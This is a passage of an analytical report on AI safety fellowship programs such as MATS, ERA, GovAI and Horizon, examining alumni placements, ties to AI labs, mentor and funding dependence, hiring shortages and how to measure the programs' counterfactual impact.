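The main weakness of such records is that programs choose whom to list. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 of them, so the four people at the British and American institutes are 15% of the list but only about 2% of all fellows. The true number of ERA alumni at such institutes is probably much closer to 4 than to the roughly 30 there would be if the list were representative. ERA chose people who are "actively working on mitigating risks from frontier AI", which excludes anyone who left the field, and it would have good reason to mention any graduate at AISI.

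Lists also go out of date. ERA still lists Claire Dennis at GovAI, although she now works on AI governance at Microsoft, according to a profile higher up on the same page. The list also uses the American institute's old name. The jobs are undated, so readers can't tell whether the other entries are current.

Complete cohort lists avoid this selection. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents the projects of 36 fellows, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) those of 16, so someone could look up all 52 in 2027. GovAI may already know where earlier cohorts went, since it has built a database of its alumni's careers, which it plans to use to improve recruitment, selection and career support. Publishing the number of alumni at each type of employer would take little extra work.

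Public records can also omit graduates who succeeded. Transformer noted that AISI's interim director, like many people who have worked in intelligence, has little online presence. A graduate who joins an intelligence agency may disappear from both LinkedIn and the program's list, and so appear to have left the field. This probably affects few people, but it makes public profiles least reliable for the most secret government work.

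### Barriers to government work

Founders Pledge describes US government hiring as slow and difficult to navigate, and says the government pays scientists and technologists much less than private companies do. It reports that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government.

Horizon removes some of these obstacles, but its ordinary route takes about ten months from the application deadline to the first day of work, compared with about four for MATS's January 2027 cohort. Applications for Horizon's 2027 fellowship closed on 30 August 2026, and most offers go out by the end of November. Training lasts from January to March, matching takes place in April and May, and most fellows start work in the summer. A graduate whose stipend is about to end may not be able to wait that long. Binghamton University also mentions a faster option for people with government or policy experience, the AI Rapid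 Response Fellowship. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says Horizon created this program because of an urgent shortage of government staff who can deal with AI security.

The pay gap between government and AI labs could grow considerably after the fellowship, when fellows who become civil servants move to government salaries. Horizon offers $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 toward benefits, to fellows with at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD. Its senior fellows get at least $190,000, close to the roughly $200,000 that Anthropic's weekly stipend of $3,850 would come to over a full year.

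Horizon's junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work and no PhD, can only go to think tanks. A recent graduate who did SPAR and then a research fellowship would probably fall into this group, and may need to work at a think tank before entering government.

Many technical fellows are also ineligible for US government jobs because of their nationality. Horizon has recruited US citizens and green card holders, while about half of MATS's fellows are international. Jobs that involve classified information require a security clearance, which is generally limited to US citizens and can take months to obtain.

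Location may help explain why AISI appears on so many lists. ARENA, Pivotal and GovAI's main fellowship are all in London, where participants can meet AISI staff at talks or over lunch. MATS began in Berkeley, where fellows are much closer to Anthropic and OpenAI than to federal agencies in Washington.

### Into and out of universities

Graduate study is a common next step after a fellowship, but few programs report how many of their alumni pursue it. It is one of the main destinations of the 40% of GovAI alumni who don't have a longer-term governance role after a year. Some Pivotal alumni have started PhDs. At least one Horizon graduate went to the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which is part of a policy research institute and could count as either a university or a think tank.

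Doctoral students who return to their degrees after a fellowship make these figures harder to interpret. In its follow-up on the 2024 extension, MATS grouped people who had entered a PhD with those who had continued one. Those continuing a PhD were already at a university, so the program didn't move them there. Ari Deller, a Summer 2026 ERA fellow, is a PhD candidate in philosophy at Cambridge. If he goes back to his thesis in the autumn, he will be an ERA graduate at a university, though he was already in academia before the fellowship.

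A fellowship can change what a PhD student works on without changing their job or degree. A 2024 fellow wrote in a testimonial for ERA that its support had helped advance the AI safety focus of their PhD. A record of jobs and degrees would not show this, although the field may have gained a researcher.

Very few of the public records list postdoctoral or faculty jobs. Carson Ezell, at Harvard, is the only person on ERA's list with a university as employer, and it is unclear from his entry whether he is a student or on staff. The difference matters because a professor can supervise new researchers for decades, while a doctoral student may leave within a few years.

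People also use the programs to leave universities. Twelve of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 in June 2026 held or were pursuing a doctorate, and eight members of the class were doctoral students when they arrived. ARENA called it the most academically senior class it had taught and said that a large proportion were doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who hoped to leave academia for AI safety. Their subjects included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Earlier classes had leaned toward mid-career software engineers, but only one person in this class came directly from such a job.

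ARENA recorded the background of everyone in its class, while ERA and Pivotal mention only selected graduates, so these records do not show that far more people leave universities through the programs than enter them. The twelve people with doctoral training also cannot all be counted as leaving academia, since some may already have been working in AI safety and others may want to finish their degrees first.

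## Mentor and project lists as evidence of ties to AI companies

Joseph Bloom and Nina Panickssery, both MATS alumni, did part of their training under researchers at frontier AI labs, but only Panickssery went on to work for one. Bloom trained under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and heads model transparency research at the UK's AI Security Institute, so a count of placements puts him in government. MATS also profiles Panickssery, who worked under Anthropic's Evan Hubinger in summer 2023, joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several groups of MATS and SPAR fellows.

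### Five kinds of dependence

The table compares how far four programs rely on labs for jobs, mentors, money, model access and research questions.

| Program | Jobs | Mentors | Money | Model access | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic | Anthropic staff | Anthropic | Mostly open models and public interfaces | Mostly proposed by Anthropic |
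| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | No graduates yet | OpenAI staff | OpenAI | API credits, no internal systems | Within OpenAI's priority areas |
| MATS | Labs are among the main employers | Labs lead roughly a tenth of streams | Philanthropy | MATS pays for compute | Depends on the mentor |
| GovAI | Some graduates join labs | GovAI's staff and network | Philanthropy | Rarely needed | Fellow's choice |

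Anthropic's program depends on the company for almost everything except special access to models. OpenAI's program is similar, and its priority research areas include privacy-preserving safety methods, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

AI companies matter to GovAI mainly as employers of some of its graduates. Its fellows do a project "of their choice", according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), and policy research seldom requires special access to a model.

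MATS buys computing power for its fellows. It offered $12,000 each for the 12 weeks of Summer 2026 and $8,000 a month for the Autumn program, about 85% more per week. This lets fellows run experiments without a lab's help, but a fellow who studies Claude through its public interface still relies on Anthropic to keep that model available at a price MATS can afford.

### Who mentors at MATS

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 56 streams for Winter 2027, with streams that appear under several tracks counted once. Some stream titles include an organization, such as Redwood Research or LawZero, while others have only a mentor's name. The middle column of the table uses the employer given in the stream's title or the mentor's MATS profile. The last column adds nine well-known researchers whose employers are public but missing from the list.

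| Mentor's employer | Streams, from MATS's pages | Streams, with nine more identified |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 1 (2%) | 6 (11%) |
| Nonprofit, smaller company or other organization | 24 (43%) | 24 (43%) |
| University | 1 (2%) | 4 (7%) |
| Government | 2 (4%) | 3 (5%) |
| Not identified | 28 (50%) | 19 (34%) |

Anthropic is the only lab with a stream named after it. Of the five added lab streams, three belong to Nanda, Joshua Engels and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, one belongs to Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, and one is Team Shard, which Alex Turner of Google DeepMind has led. The added academics are Andrew Saxe, Daniel Kang and Shafi Goldwasser. Cozmin Ududec works at the AI Security Institute. Researchers change jobs often, so one or two of these nine affiliations may be out of date.

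Some of the 19 unidentified streams could also belong to lab staff, but probably few do, because ten are in policy, biosecurity or field-building, where no lab appears.

People with two posts count once, under their main current job. Sam Bowman is on leave from a professorship at New York University and counts under Anthropic. Adin Richards, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving while studying for a PhD at Johns Hopkins, counts under Coefficient Giving. According to MATS, Sebastian Oehm runs a biotech start-up and has part-time research affiliations, so he counts under the start-up. Favoring academic posts instead would raise the university share slightly and change the lab share little.

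Labs lead 6 of the 34 streams (18%) in the empirical track, which covers experiments on models, and none of the 22 streams in other tracks. A fellow in policy or theory is therefore much less likely to have a lab mentor than one who studies AI control.

Counting streams also understates the labs' role, because Anthropic's single stream is unusually large. MATS's *Anthropic* lists 11 mentors for it, while most streams with named mentors have one or two. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a planned cohort of 100 mentors and 120 fellows. If the winter program has the same number of mentors, the 11 at Anthropic and the five other lab researchers would make up 16% of them.

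Mentors also take very different numbers of fellows. Nanda planned to take about eight people into the main Summer 2026 program, after a five-week online trial with about 32, according to DMANET (2025), a mailing list for computer scientists and mathematicians. The average at MATS is 1.2 fellows per mentor. If Nanda takes eight again and the other 15 lab mentors take the average, labs will supervise about 26 of 120 fellows:

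8 + 15 × 1.2 = 26

That is 22%, twice the labs' share of streams. The estimate is rough, since fellows often have co-mentors and the size of the Anthropic stream is unknown. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows so far, so one researcher at one lab has had a large effect on the program. A list of mentors would hardly show this.

Changes in stream names can also look like a trend. In Summer 2026, Anthropic's researchers belonged to a "megastream" shared with Redwood Research, OpenAI and others. By autumn, MATS was using nearly the same description for an "Anthropic Stream" with only Anthropic mentors. Comparing the two lists would show a new lab stream, even though Anthropic's researchers were already in the summer program. The change did narrow the choice within the stream, because dozens of researchers from several organizations had pitched projects at the summer stream's opening session.

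Lab mentors have also lost some control over admissions, since they no longer decide who gets past the first stage. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, Summer 2026 was the first cohort in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving the review to each stream.

The company-run fellowships are simpler to count because all their mentors work for the company. Some of these mentors also mentor at MATS. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* lists Bowman and Ethan Perez as potential mentors for Anthropic's fellows, and both are in Anthropic's MATS stream. An applicant can therefore work with the same researcher through either program. Anthropic pays for one, and MATS's donors pay for the other. No comparable list of GovAI's supervisors and their employers was found.

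### Who chooses the research questions

In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at the start of the program, and fellows can pitch ideas too. Fellows have about a week to try projects out before they submit their preferences. In the second week each fellow gets a project, and the person who pitched it is usually the main mentor.

According to MATS's page on the empirical track, Google DeepMind mentors differ in how much choice of project they give fellows. One expects to select projects jointly with colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers a fixed list, and tells applicants not to expect to work on their "own research idea during MATS". Another proposes about five projects but will consider a fellow's own idea if it is promising and well explained.

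Mentors outside the labs can be just as directive. Redwood Research assigns projects by default but is open to pitches. The mentors of a defensive cybersecurity stream also set the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. A biosecurity mentor in the Autumn program, by contrast, gives fellows "wide latitude" and welcomes ideas the mentor hasn't considered.

New researchers often get their first research question from a supervisor, in a doctorate as well as a fellowship. A project chosen by a lab mentor is therefore weak evidence of company influence. The evidence would be stronger if lab mentors chose different subjects from other mentors.

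For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labeled each with research themes and analyzed the labels to see what the field was training its next researchers to do. Garg had been applying for short research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and had come to see each project as a senior researcher's bet on what matters. The themes Garg singles out include interpretability.

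A count of project themes shows which subjects programs offer, but not why they offer them. For example, Nanda's stream at Google DeepMind and three of Anthropic's 11 mentors work on interpretability, but the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, also tries to explain how neural networks behave, using a more mathematical approach. If a quarter of all projects were on interpretability, that could reflect the labs' priorities or an interest shared by researchers inside and outside the labs.

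The research areas of Anthropic's own mentors are a better guide to what the company wants. Of the 11 mentors, MATS tags ten with "misalignment science", the study of how models come to act against their developers' intentions, nine with AI control and monitoring, five with robustness to attacks, and five with evaluations. None has a policy or governance tag.

Control is clearly a priority for Anthropic, but Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute also run control streams at MATS. Fabien Roger, one of Anthropic's control mentors, previously worked at Redwood. People and ideas move both ways between labs and nonprofits, so it is hard to say whose interests a control project serves.

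The unit of counting also matters for Garg's data, which combine single projects with whole streams. If every entry has the same weight, Anthropic's 11-mentor stream counts the same as one part-time SPAR project. A better test of lab influence would add the mentor's employer and the number of fellows to each entry. This could show whether lab mentors offer an unusual mix of themes. Repeating the count over several years could show whether themes appear at labs before they spread to other mentors.

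### Who pays for the independent programs

In a June notice (DMANET 2026), MATS described itself as "philanthropically-funded". Kidd wrote that MATS was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but didn't say how much of the budget the grantmaker provided. Coefficient Giving has also made grants to GovAI and Horizon, so several programs that don't rely on lab funding depend partly on the same donor.

Losing this donor would probably hurt MATS more than losing any one lab. Kidd puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so a cohort of 120 would cost about $4.9 million and three such cohorts in a year about $14.7 million. Few other donors could cover that quickly. If Anthropic withdrew its mentors, MATS would lose expertise that is hard to match, but it could fill the places because it turns away most mentor applicants.

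Coefficient Giving also supplies mentors. Richards and a colleague, Aman Patel, lead one of the nine streams in MATS's new biosecurity track, and Richards recently moved into a grantmaking role. This doesn't show that Coefficient Giving asked for the track. But fellows in that stream work for mentors whose employer funds much of MATS and may later decide on grants in the fellows' field. They might hesitate to criticize the funder's priorities, much as an Anthropic fellow might hesitate to criticize Anthropic.

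A grantmaker has no model to sell, so it has less reason than a lab to avoid research that would delay a release or support stricter rules. But when programs rely on one grantmaker, the field may come to share its blind spots. If Coefficient Giving decided a research area was unpromising, several programs could drop it at about the same time. Its money isn't completely separate from the labs either, since Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has supplied most of its grants, was an early investor in Anthropic.

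### Whether the ties steer trainees

Lab ties could change what trainees work on without anyone pressuring them. Suppose a fellow spends three months working with an Anthropic mentor on ways to monitor coding agents. The fellow leaves with a paper, a reference and skills that Anthropic needs. A project on how a regulator could check Anthropic's safety claims would have been less useful for getting a job there. If the fellow joins the company and later mentors others, as Panickssery did, the next group is likely to get similar projects. Over several years, the field could have many people who can make a lab's models safer to deploy but few who can judge whether the lab should deploy them.

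The counts of streams and fellows don't support the idea that AI labs direct the independent programs as a whole. Labs lead perhaps a tenth of MATS's streams and supervise perhaps a fifth of its fellows, and they are absent from its policy track, where questions about regulating them would mostly come up. But lab mentors do propose most of the projects in their own streams, and MATS says people in the Anthropic stream often go on to long-term safety jobs at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. A former MATS staff member now manages Anthropic's partnerships with outside safety organizations.

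One reply is that lab researchers have experience and access that outsiders lack. Jack Lindsey, for example, leads an Anthropic team that audits the company's production models by checking their internal activity for signs of deception. A mentor with that job knows which methods fail on a real system, and can keep a fellow from spending months on one that would never be used. This is a good reason for MATS to want lab mentors, but it also makes the dependence hard to avoid, because an outside mentor could not offer the same knowledge unless labs gave outsiders more access.

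Defenders can also point out that much of the work is public. By June 2026, MATS fellows had coauthored more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations, up from more than 115 papers and 5,200 citations when MATS advertised its Winter 2026 program. Publication lets other researchers find mistakes, and competitors and governments use the methods. It protects much less against a biased choice of questions, because readers see only the papers that fellows wrote.

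The third reply is that many graduates work elsewhere. Clay estimated in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that most alumni in AI safety were at nonprofits and that only 4.5% of fellows worked at labs outside a safety team. Those estimates count against the idea that the programs mainly supply staff to labs, though the number on the labs' safety teams is unknown. They are weaker evidence about whether labs influence graduates' research questions. A graduate at a nonprofit may continue a project that began under a lab mentor. But Bloom's work at the AI Security Institute can help a government check the labs, even though a lab researcher trained him.

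Some MATS projects also put pressure on the companies. One mentor in the empirical track wants fellows to hack AI systems already in use and show that they aren't secure, to force companies to invest in better alignment methods. This shows that MATS will host work that could embarrass AI companies, though a single stream isn't enough to show that fellows generally feel free to criticize them.

Whether steering is harmful depends on how far the labs' interests differ from the public's. Control research could help Anthropic sell its models, but it could also prevent an accident that would hurt people who never use them. The labs' and the public's interests conflict more over questions such as whether to delay a model or accept an outside inspection. A program with many lab mentors could therefore do little harm if other mentors covered those questions. Some MATS mentors appear to, since its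 policy track includes streams led by the Safe AI Forum and by AVERI, an institute that works on independent audits of AI companies.

MATS already has data that could show whether mentors change their fellows' later interests. Applicants rank the streams they want, and some presumably rank both a lab stream and a nonprofit stream highly. MATS could compare those who ended up with the lab mentor to similar applicants who ended up with the nonprofit mentor, using their employers and papers two years later. If the two groups were working on much the same subjects, the mentor's employer would matter less than the interests fellows brought with them. This comparison would be more informative than another count of affiliations, though imperfect because mentors also choose their fellows.

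## What employers say they need

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS asked employers what they want from the kind of people it trains. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at frontier labs, nonprofits, think tanks, for-profit safety companies and government bodies. MATS picked the organizations using its own knowledge of the field. It describes the report as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". The report rarely gives the number of interviewees who held a view, and fewer interviews covered governance than technical work.

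### The shortage of supervisors

The interviewees said that technical organizations can't grow faster than their supply of senior researchers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who can choose a research direction and pursue it with little supervision. They trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a researcher they know, more than degrees, interviews or publications.

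This would explain why fellowships lead to jobs, since a mentor can watch a candidate work for months. The finding also favors MATS, which runs a fellowship and asked for donations at the end of the report. But interviewees also said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Labs also rely heavily on their own engineers to build safety methods into production models, because this work requires years of software experience.

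Many senior researchers can evidently spare an hour or two a week for a few months to mentor newcomers, since prospective mentors have asked MATS for far more fellows than it admits. Employees need more of their time and for longer, so there is still a shortage of supervisors. Teichman also found that internal headcount limits prevented hiring at some larger organizations that clearly had room for more people.

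Governance employers complained that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. These employers thought people learn this mainly by working in or near government. They recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, as Horizon already does.

### Shortages outside research

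Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of posts and documents on hiring, also describes a shortage of senior researchers. Research managers seem particularly hard to find, although they don't need to be great researchers. The review draws on Teichman's report, so it doesn't independently confirm his findings. Zurek warns that it also relies heavily on material from Kidd and MATS, except in the section on grantmaking.

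The evidence for a shortage of experienced operations staff comes partly from five of Zurek's unpublished interviews. A small organization may need a head of operations before it can hire more researchers, because someone has to run recruitment, contracts and pay. Candidates tend to lack either experience or much interest in AI safety.

Demand for security specialists is easier to document. Of the 645 postings from six AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026, 314 listed information security as a main skill. Zurek found very few programs that train people for this work.

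Zurek also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, who distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. But the total is still small enough that a few departures could delay grants across the field.

Employers also have trouble finding generalists, such as program managers and chiefs of staff. In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), Topaz, agucova and Bates report that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may draw hundreds of applications but often only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* adds that the few suitable candidates for such competitive jobs tend to get several offers, so when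 one organization hires someone, another's post can go unfilled.

Some employers have had less trouble finding candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, and that one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. The difference may be partly due to what employers require. Topaz and colleagues count only applicants who share the organization's mission and already know a good deal about AI safety. In *New talent*, five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. An experienced manager from another industry could fail these questions and still be good at the job.

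Lowering the requirements would carry some risk. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. But caution can also slow hiring. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person.

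### Do research fellowships filter out other talent?

Clay, who compiled the career profiles, argued in August 2025 that the training system causes some of these shortages. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. An aspiring organizer or advocate may therefore have to compete for a research place first. In Clay's example, a person at the 94th percentile in research would narrowly miss a fellowship that accepts 5% of applicants, but could be at the 99th percentile in government or advocacy work.

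Clay thought research fellowships also give people an advantage in jobs outside research. Suppose two people apply for a senior management post. One did MATS and rose to research manager, while the other has a business degree and managed teams at a technology company before discovering AI safety. Clay thought many employers would see the first as more committed to the mission, even though MATS is a normal career step for a researcher.

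An experienced hiring manager replied with another reason to prefer the first candidate. The manager had taught technical people to manage, but could not give the second candidate enough technical understanding to set priorities. Clay said this changed their mind. A former civil servant agreed, and recalled teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at another organization, all of whom dropped out.

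These replies apply most strongly to jobs that involve managing researchers, and much less to jobs running events, lobbying or handling finances. Of 349 leadership postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, 52% listed management as a main skill and under 9% listed research. The board lists only the most important skills for each job, so more of these jobs may need some technical knowledge, but few seem to need a trained researcher.

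The imbalance between programs is large even on a broader count. Topaz and colleagues list seven programs for people outside research, with about 300 fellows in 2026, compared with an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows. The rise from Clay's three programs to seven isn't evidence of growth, because the longer list includes Talos and Tarbell, which were already in Clay's dataset, as well as Horizon and two incubators for new organizations. Topaz and colleagues estimate that only 5 to 10 field-builders (people who recruit, train and connect others in the field) get jobs each year through the programs meant for them.

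Programs have started to respond:

- Kairos and Constellation ran the first Generator Residency from June to August 2026, with 15 to 30 places for generalists. Residents designed and carried out their own projects, with mentors from organizations such as METR and Redwood Research.
- ML4Good created a governance version of its camp for people who don't plan to become researchers.
- MATS now has its track for founders and field-builders, and Anthropic has its security track.

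Topaz and colleagues also used the generalist gap to promote the Generator Residency, which they announced in the same post. The residency replaced Astra's field-building track, which had only two fellows in the first half of 2026. Its organizers hope that most residents who look for work will have full-time jobs within 12 months, a goal that can first be tested in August 2027.

### The argument about founders

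Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field needs more people to start organizations. Researchers often get more status, better pay and easier access to good offices and advisers, so capable people have little reason to become founders. By Kidd's figures, mentor applications to MATS grow by about 50% a year and fellow applications grow faster, but the number of working researchers grows by only 25%. New organizations and training programs could take in more of these applicants. Kidd also criticizes grantmakers for sometimes deliberately holding back young organizations, and wants funders to invite proposals for new ones.

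Kidd admits that being a founder and field-builder creates a conflict of interest, and calls many of the claims "hot takes". The sharpest critic in the comments agreed that more people should found organizations but thought the argument was weak. The critic said that if growth were the goal, existing organizations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could already absorb large numbers of people. In the critic's experience, the best organizations came from founders who had written a lot about AI risk and understood the problem well. The critic thought that encouraging young people to start companies would mostly produce businesses that sell training environments to labs.

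Kidd knew of only two such businesses that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The critic replied that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Neither side had data on what the 150 organizations had achieved.

Zurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. Zurek guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organizations a year and that perhaps only a few have much effect. Some professionals become founders because they can't find a job. Five people interviewed for *New talent* had started building something of their own after months of applying for jobs, and three more were considering it.

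More founders would not automatically solve the shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher who leaves Redwood Research to start a nonprofit creates junior jobs at the nonprofit but leaves Redwood with one fewer person to supervise its own juniors. The field gains most when founders come from outside it, or when the new organization can train people existing employers had no room for.

### More fellows than new jobs

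An informal count in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in AI safety, some 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. If that number grew by 25% in a year, the rate Kidd gives for researchers, there would be about 275 additional jobs:

1,100 × 0.25 = 275

Dividing 275 by the estimated 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows gives 11% to 14%, but this is not a placement rate.

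The number of fellows differs from the number of people looking for full-time work. The programs that Topaz and colleagues list for the estimate include SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which are part-time, and a person who does two of the listed programs in the same year counts twice.

The 275 jobs are also only the net increase. If a tenth of the existing staff left during the year, employers would have another 110 posts to fill. Some jobs would go to people who never did a fellowship, and some fellows would start a PhD or another fellowship.

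The count of staff is uncertain. It includes about 25 people at OpenAI, but Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that roughly 200 people work on safety there, out of about 373 at four labs. Topaz and colleagues think the whole field has a few thousand researchers. If it has 3,000, the same growth rate would give 750 new research jobs.

Counts of AI safety organizations also miss people who do safety research elsewhere. Two major machine learning conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, according to a language model's classification of their abstracts. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had an identifiable link to an established AI safety organization or funder. A fellow who joins an ordinary university lab and publishes on interpretability may therefore have a safety job that these counts leave out.

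The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 AI safety and security postings in the three years to March 2026, or about 1,200 a year, and 43% of them listed research as a main skill. Postings are an imprecise count of jobs, because some cover several jobs, organizations sometimes advertise the same job twice, and many jobs never appear on the board. The figures suggest stiff competition for research jobs, especially among people with similar experience, but measuring how many fellows found work would require tracking them individually.

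### Automation and junior jobs

AI may make the competition worse. MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage projects and help others do research. In late 2025, technical employers mostly wanted Iterators. But most of the technical organizations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experiments.

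Employers also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. In their experience, senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept such code, and someone has to rewrite it later.

These are forecasts, and MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate its similar report from May 2024 was. But some employers say the change has begun. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with long experience "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

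*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) makes the same argument about alignment research. AI is rapidly automating the technical work, but people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones matter. Africa thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months and wants the field to stop funding people mainly to carry out experiments. That would remove much of the work from which newcomers now learn to do research.

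Job advertisements in 2026 also favored experienced people. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 roles open on 17 June at eight AI safety organizations, excluding frontier labs. Only 6%, or about four roles, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. A role counted as early-career if its title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or if the advertisement asked for at most two years of experience. Nearly half of the roles were in neither group, and some of those may also be open to newcomers.

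Data from a single point in time can't show that junior jobs are disappearing, or that automation is the reason. Employers with too few supervisors would advertise for senior people even if AI couldn't write any code. Comparing the same organizations over several years would give better evidence, and the case for automation as the cause would be stronger if junior hiring fell most in the kinds of work AI does best.

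Automation could also increase demand for researchers. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. By May 2026, he was describing automation as multiplying output, according to Fortune (2026). If automation makes safety experiments easier to run, many more projects could be worth doing, and someone would have to choose each one and check the results. Anthropic still takes newcomers, but as temporary fellows instead of permanent junior staff.

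The greater danger may be to the training of future supervisors. In Anthropic's research on its own workforce, some employees reported fewer chances to mentor because colleagues now take their questions to Claude first. One said that junior people asked questions less often. Senior staff could use the time this saves to supervise more people. But if juniors get fewer jobs and less advice, fewer of them will develop the judgment that employers say they want, and the shortage of senior researchers could last much longer.

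### How far the field has professionalized

**Entry routes.** The standard way into technical research is a selective research fellowship, which people reach by several routes. Topaz and colleagues describe a common path from BlueDot through ARENA, SPAR and MATS to a junior research job, but few of the MATS fellows in Clay's profiles listed an earlier fellowship. Generalists have no comparable way in. They typically run a university group and hope that a field-building organization hires them, or rely on personal contacts.

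**Credentials.** A place at MATS works as an informal credential. The hiring manager who replied to Clay said that employers understand what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. But Teichman's interviewees put most weight on recommendations from mentors they know, and these mean less to an employer who has never heard of the mentor. They suggested that every fellow leave with a standard evaluation of research judgment, speed, communication and independence. Career changers have a harder time, and nine of those interviewed for *New talent* didn't know which qualifications or experience employers wanted.

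One interviewee compared this with the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States. Graduates in any subject took the same national assessment, and every federal agency recognized the result. AI safety has no such shared test, since GovAI's exam covers only its own policy course.

**Specialized roles.** The field has changed more here. Frontier labs distinguish between researchers who test new safety methods and engineers who build them into products, and research managers have become a recognized group. Smaller organizations are often less clear about what they want. Five interviewees in *New talent* described job advertisements that combined several functions, and four said the job titles didn't match those used in other industries. A few pointed out that the field hardly recognizes product management or strategic communications as separate professions.

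A researcher can move from a fellowship to an extension, a residency and a permanent job, and eventually supervise others. The hardest step is getting the first permanent job, because employers want people who need little supervision. Zurek argues that running an organization often brings little more status or pay than doing research, so good researchers have few reasons to move into leadership. Grantmaking has no fixed place in this sequence. 80,000 Hours describes it as work that people often reach after becoming experts in a field, but one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving started there straight after graduate school.

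## Whether programs change careers or select people who would have entered anyway

MATS accepts roughly one applicant in twenty. People chosen that carefully would probably do well even if the program taught them nothing, so their later careers don't show that it helped. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later. That 80% placement rate could mean the program changed ten careers, if 70 of those 80 fellows would have found such work anyway, or fifty, if only 30 would have.

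A program's counterfactual impact is the difference between what its graduates did and what they would have done without it. A program can have a large impact on its graduates without making the field bigger, because an employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good. For example, if a fellowship helps one candidate beat another to a job at Redwood Research, that candidate's career changes, but Redwood still has the same number of researchers.

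### An audit of 17 programs

An evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programs conducted the 2026 audit of 17 programs. The evaluator used AI to search for figures, then checked each one against the program's own pages. The audit includes MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact, Horizon and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Four of the 17 entries are Kairos and programs it runs, so the audit covers about 14 separate organizations. It does not include GovAI, which follows its alumni for a year.

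| What the evaluator looked for | Programs that publish it |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind the outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats about the method beside the main figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles within six months", but doesn't define such roles or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but it gives this figure only in recruitment posts.

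AI Safety Camp, one of the least well funded programs in the audit, is the only one that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors, Holton and Yagudin, disclosed that the directors of their firm, Arb Research, had attended the camp. Their *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tentatively concluded that paying to create new researchers this way is slightly more valuable than funding a typical safety project, though the answer depends heavily on one's views about AI safety. They also warned that the camp attracts people already interested in the subject, so those who seem to have advanced because of it may not have needed it.

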